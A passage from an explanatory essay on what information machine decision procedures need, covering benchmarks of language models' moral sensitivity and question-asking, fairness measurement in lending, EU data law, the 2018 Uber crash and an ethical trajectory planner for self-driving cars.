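- **Asking for missing facts:** it should find out whether B is breathing normally.
- **Changing the verdict when a decisive fact changes:** if the caller adds that B is now sitting up and talking, a system that counts survivors should send the ambulance to A instead.

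A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers need to test them separately. For example, a model that always sent the ambulance to B would pass any test that only added irrelevant details, such as barking dogs, but it would still send the ambulance to B after being told that B had recovered.

### Finding the relevant facts

Most tests of moral judgement use vignettes, short scenarios whose writers have already cut the irrelevant details and described the rest in morally loaded words. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments to test how much this helps. In the first, six models and a group of people without philosophical training responded to 12 published vignettes. For each one, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information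 they wanted. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs.

Four of the six models were significantly better than the human respondents at identifying relevant features. The results imply that an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's list to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details mixed in with the relevant features. This time three models were significantly worse than the untrained people at finding the relevant features, and none was significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% to 41%. In the first experiment, four models were also better than people at naming further information that might matter, but in the second only Gemini 1.5 Flash was.

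The second set of scenarios differed from the first in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the irrelevant details. The human benchmark was the best response to each vignette, which is a higher standard than an average person would set. All six models tested are now old.

Several of the same researchers later obtained a more favourable result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added noise, which was a short emotional story, some irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat. A program then scored how similar in meaning the two lists for each case were. Each model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared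 with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Noise often changed how many features a model listed but changed their content little.

A stable list may still be a bad one. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic answer every time would get a perfect score. The score is also an average over features, so it can hide the loss of the feature that decides the case. Suppose a model lists ten features and, with noise, nine have close matches that score 0.9, but the decisive one disappears and its nearest match scores 0.6. The average is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models achieved.

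Models can also recognise relevant considerations but leave them out of their answers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, studied this with MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. It has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 such points, according to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). Zhu and Lazar had models write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered, giving more weight to more important points.

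| Model | Model's own list | Model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original benchmark underestimated the models. A designer could use this ability by having a model list the considerations before it decides. But the list from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that a model can match many of the philosophers' points by listing common concerns, such as consent and the interests of everyone affected, without much attention to the particular case.

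### Do the stated reasons match the facts behind the answer?

Even a model that lists the right features may reach its verdict for other reasons. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) preceded moral questions with short, irrelevant emotional passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

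Some of the questions had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the better action, by about 30 percentage points on average. When the models judged other people's everyday behaviour, the passages changed the probability of a verdict by an average of 6 to 48 points, depending on the model and the verdict. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect for two of them. The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller.

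Shaw and colleagues then compared verdicts with stated reasons, using 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each model gave a verdict and a short explanation, and a program identified the moral values in the explanation, such as fairness or loyalty. The irrelevant passages changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 percentage points on average, but the values in the explanations did not vary significantly. Someone who read only the explanations could therefore have missed the passages' influence. The program recognised only five broad values, so it may have overlooked smaller changes.

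The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be more revealing. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length about a scenario that followed an irrelevant passage about an untidy roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered how this might affect the decision. Although the model explicitly discussed what the passage might imply, reasoning at length did not substantially reduce the effect.

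Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same emotional passages and found that newer models' lists of features hardly changed. This doesn't show that those models' verdicts are stable, because in the Reddit test the verdicts changed even though the values in the explanations stayed the same. A test of the newer models would have to measure both the features they list and the verdicts they give.

### Asking for what is missing

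Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of these, they knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer, so they could check whether a model had collected enough information separately from whether its answer was right. A model may answer correctly by guessing. In an earlier medical test, one model with 30 billion parameters was right in roughly 60–70% of cases before it had asked anything.

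On the logic problems, models almost always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Even when they could choose which facts to request, no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems, or the right three in more than 20%. The models could solve the same problems when the researchers supplied the facts, so their main weakness was identifying which facts they needed. The main tests used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, none of which is current.

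A poor first question did little harm if the model followed it with a useful one. When several facts were missing, models that asked questions over more turns tended to do better. A model's statement that it lacked information did not predict whether it would collect enough, but models that named specific missing facts in their reasoning were more likely to succeed.

The order of questions also mattered in medical problems based on diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines and textbooks. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even if they collected every fact they needed. A fast-and-frugal tree avoids this problem because its designer has already chosen the questions and their order.

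The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of whether it notices missing facts. *PSEBench* (2026) contains 1,362 patient-safety incident reports, each missing a needed fact. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.5, asked roughly one question per report, while models specialised for medicine almost never asked. The small Llama 3.1 8B asked at least four questions about most reports but seldom identified the missing fact. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

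A model may also need to question what it has been told. *When and What to Ask* (2026) presents a benchmark with two parts. One removes details that a model needs or makes them vague, and the other adds confident false claims to a complete question. A dispatcher faces this kind of false claim when a caller wrongly insists that an unconscious person is only drunk.

### Questions in medical conversations

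OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a widely used test of medical conversations. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), it has 5,000 conversations, and doctors wrote criteria for each one, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. A model's score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points available, with a minimum of 0. One of the seven themes, context-seeking, tests whether a model recognises that important details are missing and asks for them. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) counts 594 conversations on this theme.

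According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models had doubled their average scores within a year when the benchmark appeared, but they still didn't reliably seek context. Newer models score higher overall. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18, while the five best models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 0.61 and 0.63. However, these totals combine questioning with accuracy, clarity and other qualities, so they don't show whether models have become better at asking for missing information.

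HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0.

A model can cover every possibility in a long answer instead of asking which one applies. Long answers can earn more points, so the newer benchmark adjusts scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5. It also applies a similar adjustment to the hardest 1,000 conversations in the original benchmark, which raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 38.6 to 41.2 and lowers Claude Opus 5's from 38.3 to 32.0.

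Both benchmarks score a single reply, so they can measure whether a model asks a good question but not what it would do with the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with several turns, in which patients began with a vague or misleading complaint. It tested three models on four cases. In nine of the 12 combinations, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any question. When given instructions on how to conduct a first consultation, the models did this in none of the 12, but they still did not reliably obtain the decisive facts.

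*AIPatient Arena* (2026) used health records to simulate patients and found that models often failed to ask about past illnesses and allergies or to follow up on unclear answers. These omissions can be important because, for example, an allergy can make an otherwise suitable drug dangerous.

Sometimes a model shouldn't ask any questions. When a patient has clear signs of an emergency, such as a stroke, the scoring rules of *PatientAgentBench* (2026) treat immediate referral as correct and don't penalise a model for skipping questions. As in the ambulance case, waiting for an answer can do more harm than the answer would prevent.

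### Changing the answer when a fact changes

The tests with emotional passages and irrelevant details check whether models ignore facts that don't matter. The opposite test would change one decisive fact, such as whether a patient had consented to an operation, and check whether the model's verdict changes.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, studied a related question in diagnosis. They showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 invented patients, without saying how much was missing. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. If it asked, it chose a question from a list and then had to give a diagnosis or pass the case on.

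To test whether the chosen fact helped, the researchers compared it with a random one from the same list. They did this only for Qwen 3.8 27B, in 105 cases where it requested more information.

| Result after the new fact | Fact chosen by the model | Fact picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Model gives a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that are correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

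The model appeared more likely to give a diagnosis when it had a fact it had chosen, but its diagnoses were no more likely to be correct. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a model that asks a sensible question will use the answer well.

The study also compared Qwen with Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. At least two of the three chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was available, Qwen still asked for more evidence half the time, while Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how much information its system requests before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its choices. The study also has no agreed answer for when a model should ask for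 more evidence. The three models are recent, but none is among the strongest available in December 2026.

### Can a model look the facts up itself?

A model connected to records and other tools may not need to ask anyone. In the ambulance case, it could read the call log, find out where the second ambulance was and, if the law allowed, check A's medical history. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* describes, tests this kind of work with 100 tasks that involve retrieving information from electronic health records and acting on it. Each task has about seven checks, and a model must pass all of them to complete the task. A model that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 70% of tasks with seven checks.

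More information can also discourage useful questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask what it means. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A relevant document may still lack the missing fact. A list of a drug's dangers, for example, doesn't show whether a particular patient is allergic to it.

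How tools affect a machine's information requirements depends on its decision procedure. A consequentialist machine can use them to find survival rates from similar cases, but not to learn B's present condition or to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

A record of the fact that triggers a rule helps a deontological machine. A language model could find the promise to A in the log in seconds, but it would still have to interpret any vague wording and ask A about any exceptions that weren't logged.

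When gathering information causes less harm, a satisficing machine can be justified in searching longer. In the earlier example of a dispatcher calling hospitals, the best minimum survival chance to accept was 0.80, which takes four calls on average to find. If a tool cut the harm from each delay to a tenth, the machine should raise that minimum to about 0.87, and it would check about 13 hospitals on average.

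A fast-and-frugal tree uses few of the facts the tools could find, but a language model could answer the tree's questions from ordinary speech. The tree would set the questions and their order, so the system would no longer rely on the model to identify the missing facts. The model would still have to interpret the replies. If a caller said that B was "just sleeping it off", the model would need to ask whether anyone had tried to wake B.

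## Which information may a machine collect to decide better?

A dispatch system with access to medical records, phone cameras and location data could collect much more information about A and B than whether one of them is unresponsive. Each extra input might prevent a mistake, but each also has drawbacks, some of which affect people who never called an ambulance. The input-selection problem that Lundgren describes is how to weigh these drawbacks against the possible benefit.

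Even a machine that reasons perfectly will treat two situations alike if they differ only in a fact it can't detect. Lundgren points out that it can also make the opposite mistake of treating situations differently because it can't detect a fact that offsets their other differences.

For example, an emergency line might record a caller's pulse and breathing rate, but not whether the caller has just been running. The system will send help to a healthy runner but not to a healthy person on a sofa, although both need the same response. It will also treat the runner like a heart patient with the same pulse and breathing rate, who needs a different response.

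### The grandmother problem

Adding the missing fact can do more harm than the mistakes. Lundgren shows this with an example from the debate about self-driving cars. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two people, and that it ought to spare a grandmother before a child, but a child before any other adult. A car that recognises only children and adults will spare the child and hit the grandmother. (Lundgren doesn't claim that being a grandmother really matters.)

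The car could use its cameras to look for old women, which takes little more than the image analysis it already needs. But some grandmothers are young and some old women have no grandchildren, so the car would still make mistakes. To make fewer, it would need face recognition and a database that records who is a grandmother. It could then identify the people it passed, and all the cars in a city would form a system of mass surveillance. Pedestrians would lose their privacy without getting any benefit, and they couldn't opt out by not buying the car. Machine learning doesn't remove the problem, because the program would still need data from which to predict who is a grandmother.

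Restricting a machine to data that look harmless isn't safe, because such data can reveal sensitive facts. Lundgren cites research in which people's Facebook "likes" predicted their political leaning, their sexuality and whether their parents had separated before they turned 21. Someone could use such predictions to manipulate or blackmail people. Designers therefore have reason to limit all data about people, including data that don't look sensitive.

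Extra inputs also cost money, because the designer has to buy sensors and process what they record. They usually make a system harder to understand too, just as a decision tree with 20 questions is harder to follow than one with three. People appealing a decision need an explanation of it, and accident investigators need to trace how the machine got from input to output. Lundgren offers this only as a rule of thumb, since a person may need to understand the result but not the whole model. He also mentions the philosopher Alex London's objection that putting explanations before accuracy in medicine could leave diseases undiagnosed.

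### Fewer inputs before a deadline

More inputs take longer to process. Lundgren argues that a machine with fewer inputs can therefore make the better decision when time is short, whether it follows rules or compares consequences. If a machine's rule has a probability threshold and the machine has to stop before it has processed everything, it may wrongly place the probability above or below that threshold. A machine that compares expected results may also have to stop while its estimates still favor the worse option.

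Both can happen in the ambulance case. Suppose four facts about B are enough to put the probability of cardiac arrest at 0.40, but the designer has added six more, and the system processes the ten in no particular order. When time runs out, it has processed five, including only two of the useful four, and its estimate is 0.15. The threshold for sending the ambulance to B is 0.2 for the system that counts survivors, and could be 0.3 for one that keeps promises. Both systems therefore send the ambulance to A, though they would have sent it to B if they had used only the four useful facts.

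The designer could have the system process the most useful facts first, as a fast-and-frugal tree does. This works if the same facts are useful in every case, but the six extra inputs might be decisive for another patient. Lundgren points out that finding the best balance between speed and accuracy requires knowing in advance how much a delay would improve accuracy in each situation.

### Should designers settle idealised cases first?

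Lundgren complains that writers on the ethics of self-driving cars have largely neglected the cars' inputs. Many of them start from idealised cases in which the car knows all the facts.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of trolley cases. An idealised case can isolate one feature of an act and show whether it matters morally. It can do this even if cars may never face such tidy choices, just as the ideal gas law describes many real gases accurately although no gas is ideal. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the pedestrians die, or drive into the motorcyclist, who then dies instead. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, minimising harm isn't all that matters, and there may be a moral difference between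 killing people and letting them die.

Keeling then handles probabilities with expected utility. He defines outcomes broadly, so their values can reflect whether the car killed someone or only let them die. Idealised cases help settle these values, and Keeling argues that it is pointless to discuss expected utility until we have settled what utility is. He was replying to Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who hold that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. The dispute has continued. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) describes the usefulness of trolley cases as controversial among philosophers.

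Lundgren objects that uncertainty raises moral questions that don't arise when everyone knows what will happen, such as whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk and whether it is fair for some to bear more risk than others. He also criticises the "science-fiction presumption", the assumption that a machine has abilities that no current machine has. For example, the philosopher Derek Leben supposes that a car can estimate each person's chance of survival under each option. A rule for such a car gives little guidance to someone designing a car that can't do this.

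Keeling concedes that instructions like Leben's make implausible assumptions about what a car knows, and that idealised cases can't supply the whole answer, partly because they leave out facts such as who caused the danger. He thinks such cases help to find a criterion of rightness, which engineers, philosophers and others can then use when designing the car. According to Lundgren, Keeling seems to have taken a different approach in a later thesis.

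The two methods are partly compatible. Idealised cases can help to identify which facts matter, and a designer who didn't know which facts matter would have no reason to choose one sensor over another. But idealised cases can't show whether a car should have face recognition. Someone who shares Keeling's view could treat the choice of sensors as a separate decision under uncertainty and count the loss of privacy among its outcomes. The designer would then be comparing whole designs, as Lundgren recommends.

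### Five steps for evaluating a design

Lundgren proposes five steps, and expects that people may have to go back and forth between them:

1. Decide what the machine's decisions should achieve, morally speaking.
2. Find out which technical options could achieve it.
3. Identify the ethical costs of each option, such as a loss of privacy or transparency.
4. Judge how much accuracy and reliability would justify those costs, and whether another option would protect people better.
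5. If decisions are urgent, reconsider all of this with the time limit in mind.

Suppose the ambulance service aims to save as many lives as possible. It could rely on callers' descriptions, which are right 90% of the time, or switch on the camera in the caller's phone, which would reveal B's condition for certain. The video would also show the inside of people's homes and anyone else there.

In the ambulance case, the caller's description is worth 0.038 expected lives and certainty is worth 0.06. The camera therefore adds 0.022, or about one life in every 45 similar cases. The service has to decide whether this justifies the intrusion. The benefit disappears if the delay in starting the video lowers B's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 5.5 percentage points.

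### Checking whether a lender is fair

Rules against discrimination differ greatly in the information they require. Suppose a bank's program decides who gets a loan. One rule forbids the program to use applicants' ethnicity. The simplest way to guarantee this is to give the program no record of ethnicity. Another rule requires the program to make mistakes equally often for each ethnic group. Checking this requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity and whether the applicant would repay.

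A program can follow the first rule and break the second. Suppose group 1 includes many recent immigrants, who repay reliably but have short credit histories. The program isn't given anyone's ethnicity, but it tends to reject people with short histories. The table shows the results for 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and will repay | 56 | 54 |
| Approved, but will default | 4 | 6 |
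| Rejected, but would have repaid | 24 | 6 |
| Rejected, and would have defaulted | 16 | 34 |

Four common measures of fairness give different impressions of this program. Each also requires different information, in addition to the program's decisions.

| Measure | Definition | Group 1 | Group 2 | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants whom the bank approves | 60% | 60% | Ethnicity |
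| Repayment rate | Share of approved applicants who repay | 93% | 90% | Ethnicity, and repayment by approved applicants |
| False rejection rate | Share of those who would repay whom the bank rejects | 30% | 10% | Ethnicity, and whether every applicant would repay |
| False approval rate | Share of those who would default whom the bank approves | 20% | 15% | Ethnicity, and whether every applicant would repay |

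The approval rates suggest that the program treats the groups equally, and the repayment rates suggest that it may be slightly too generous to group 2. But it wrongly rejects reliable applicants three times as often in group 1 as in group 2.

The bank can't calculate either error rate from its own records, because someone who doesn't get a loan has nothing to repay. It knows only that it rejected 40 people in each group. If none of them would have repaid, the false rejection rate is 0 in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 42% in group 1 and 43% in group 2. The records therefore don't show which group the program treats worse. Employers have the same problem, since they don't see how rejected applicants would have done the job.

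The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it made 100 such loans in each group, about 60 borrowers in group 1 and 15 in group 2 would repay. This would reveal the difference, but about 125 borrowers would default, costing the bank money and possibly harming the borrowers. A cheaper method is to estimate repayment from approved applicants with similar records, but this fails if the rejected applicants differ in ways the records don't show. The bank could also ask other lenders how its rejected applicants had repaid them, but this would require collecting more personal data and would leave out people who couldn't get a loan anywhere.

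Even complete data wouldn't determine whether the bank should equalise error rates or approval rates. If it reduced group 1's error rates to those of group 2, it would approve 75% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, because more people in group 1 would repay.

### What EU law allows

The data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, the principle doesn't simply mean collecting as little as possible. The GDPR also forbids the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank faces fewer legal obstacles when it compares error rates between men and women than between ethnic groups.

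The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, permits some use of special categories to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. Providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, may "exceptionally" use such data as far as is strictly necessary, if they meet all of these conditions:

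- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the provider documents.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
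- The provider records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), as well as the providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use it if a bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bank that bought its program from another company can therefore do its own bias checks, although the new permission does not require it to.

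The AI Act classes programs that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. The permission to use special categories of personal data already applies, but providers of these programs don't have to examine their data for bias until 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the use of special categories remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, and the final text includes both requirements.

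Article 4a solves only part of the bank's problem. The bank may use data on ethnicity to look for bias, but it still can't observe repayment by people who never got a loan. Since it must delete the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

Lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the member states opposed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, but negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. Data minimisation still applies to AI systems, because the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force apart from a few specific exceptions.

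### Does less data make decisions worse?

Collecting less data doesn't always reduce accuracy. Designers often remove variables that add little to a program's predictions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, explains that they traditionally did this to simplify models and to stop them from learning accidental patterns in a sample. Heuristics can do well with few data because they also avoid learning such patterns. Removing variables protects privacy too, but only partly, because the usual methods require the designer to collect every variable first to find out which ones to remove, and they keep the remaining variables in full detail.

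*Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) reports experiments with data from internet-connected devices. It recommends first reducing the data to 10–15 variables, then minimising them further as long as accuracy falls by no more than about 1%. In most cases, this limit struck a good balance between predicting accurately and making users harder to identify.

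A small average loss of accuracy can still be unfair if it falls mainly on one group. Suppose a program makes decisions about 10,000 people, and its accuracy falls by one percentage point, so it makes 100 more mistakes. If all 100 are about people in one group of 500, that group's error rate rises by 20 percentage points. The designer could notice this only by knowing who belongs to the group.

More data could make the bank's program fairer. Suppose records of rent payments would identify 16 of the 24 reliable applicants in group 1 whom the program wrongly rejects. Approving those 16 would lower the false rejection rate in group 1 from 30% to 10%, the same as in group 2. The bank could limit the intrusion by asking for rent records only from the 80 of the 200 applicants it would otherwise reject.

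## What can a self-driving vehicle know, and which procedures can it use?

A self-driving car gets most of its information about the road from three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, radar does the same with radio waves, and cameras detect colours, signs and traffic lights. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with ranges of up to 180 metres, and 11 cameras. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in 2024 that its sixth-generation system could detect objects up to 500 metres away. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), a car covers 100 metres in five seconds and 500 metres in 25.

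The software has to turn these measurements into facts that a decision procedure can use. It detects an object, classifies it as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, tracks its position and predicts where it will go. The prediction usually depends on the classification and the earlier positions, so an error in an early step can cause errors in later ones.

### A pedestrian the system never recognised

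On 18 March 2018, Uber's test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

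| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
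| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

At the first detection the car was about 110 metres away and needed only about 41 metres to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. Needless braking endangers people behind the car, but a delay in a real emergency endangers people in front of it.

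The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

The missing fact was the woman's path, which any decision procedure would have needed. A consequentialist procedure needs it to estimate the chance of a collision, and a procedure that follows a rule against hitting people needs it to determine whether the rule applies. Her successive positions showed where she was heading, so predicting her path did not require knowing what she was. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

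Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted it with a simpler emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

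### What the Moral Machine told people

The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, gave respondents much more information than Uber's car had. It collected about 40 million decisions on imaginary crashes in which a car with failed brakes could stay on course or swerve, and it showed who would die in each case. The characters differed in age, sex and fitness, and some had a social role, such as doctor, executive, criminal or homeless person. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

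| Fact | In the survey | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| What each option leads to | Certain | A range of probabilities |
| Whether an object is a person | Given | An inference that may be wrong |
| Age and sex | Given | A guess from camera images |
| Occupation or criminal record | Given | Unavailable unless the car identifies the person |
| Options | Two | Many combinations of steering and braking |

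The answers are evidence about which traits people think matter, but they don't show what a car should do if it is 60% sure that an object is a child. A car that used people's occupations would also require the kind of surveillance that makes the grandmother case troubling.

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a self-driving vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the people by their personal characteristics. An ethics commission that advised the government in 2017 had listed age, sex and physical or mental condition among the forbidden grounds. It also said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.

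The ban reduces the information a car needs. It concerns the choice between victims, so a car can still recognise a child and slow down because children may run into the road. But the ban can make forecasts of harm less accurate, because the same impact usually injures an old person more severely than a young one.

### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that compares consequences without using age or sex. At each time step it does the following:

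1. Generate many paths that the car could take.
2. Calculate the risk to each road user on each path.
3. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, depending on whether they avoid collisions and keep the risk acceptable, for example.
4. Take the highest level that contains any paths, and choose the path with the lowest cost from it.

The risk to a person is

*R* = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find *p*, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. To find *H*, the planner first calculates how suddenly a collision would change each party's velocity. If road users A and B have masses *m*_A and *m*_B and speeds *v*_A and *v*_B, and *α* is the angle between their directions, the change for A is

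Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 × *v*_A × *v*_B × cos *α*)

Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg and travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The planner converts each velocity change into a harm score, using a formula fitted to US crash records that also accounts for where the impact occurs. It uses one version of the formula for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

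A car can measure speeds and angles, but it has to infer the mass of other road users from their type. If the software mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle, as Uber's did, the planner would use the wrong harm formula as well as the wrong path.

The planner combines four principles for distributing risk:

- **Overall risk:** keep the average risk to all road users low.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small.
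- **Worst-off:** keep the greatest harm anyone could suffer low, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to risks faced by the people who created them.

The cost of a path's risk is a weighted sum of the figures for the first three principles, minus a discount for responsibility. The worst-off principle ignores probability, so its figure can be much larger than the others. To reduce it, the planner raises the greatest harm, a number between 0 and 1, to a power *γ* of at least 1.

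These principles can conflict, as the sum and worst-off rules for welfare can. Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist or swing wide towards an oncoming car. The risks below are invented and much higher than those of everyday driving.

| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.001 | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.010 |
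| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.010 |
| Average risk | 0.0070 | 0.0080 |
| Average difference between two people's risks | 0.0133 | 0.0040 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Passing close has the lower average risk and the lower greatest harm, but it puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist. If each principle has a weight of 1 and nobody is specially responsible, the choice depends on *γ*. At 20, passing close scores 0.0203 and swinging wide scores 0.0235, so the car takes the lower score and passes close. At 30, the score for swinging wide falls to 0.0132, so the car swings wide. Two designers who agree on every fact and every weight could therefore still build cars that act differently, because they chose different values of *γ*.

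The responsibility discount requires more information. A road user gets a larger discount for breaking traffic rules, for driving a heavy vehicle or for having had more room to avoid the collision. The discount never reaches 100%, so the planner always gives some weight to everyone's safety. But the car can't tell whether a pedestrian ran into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker.

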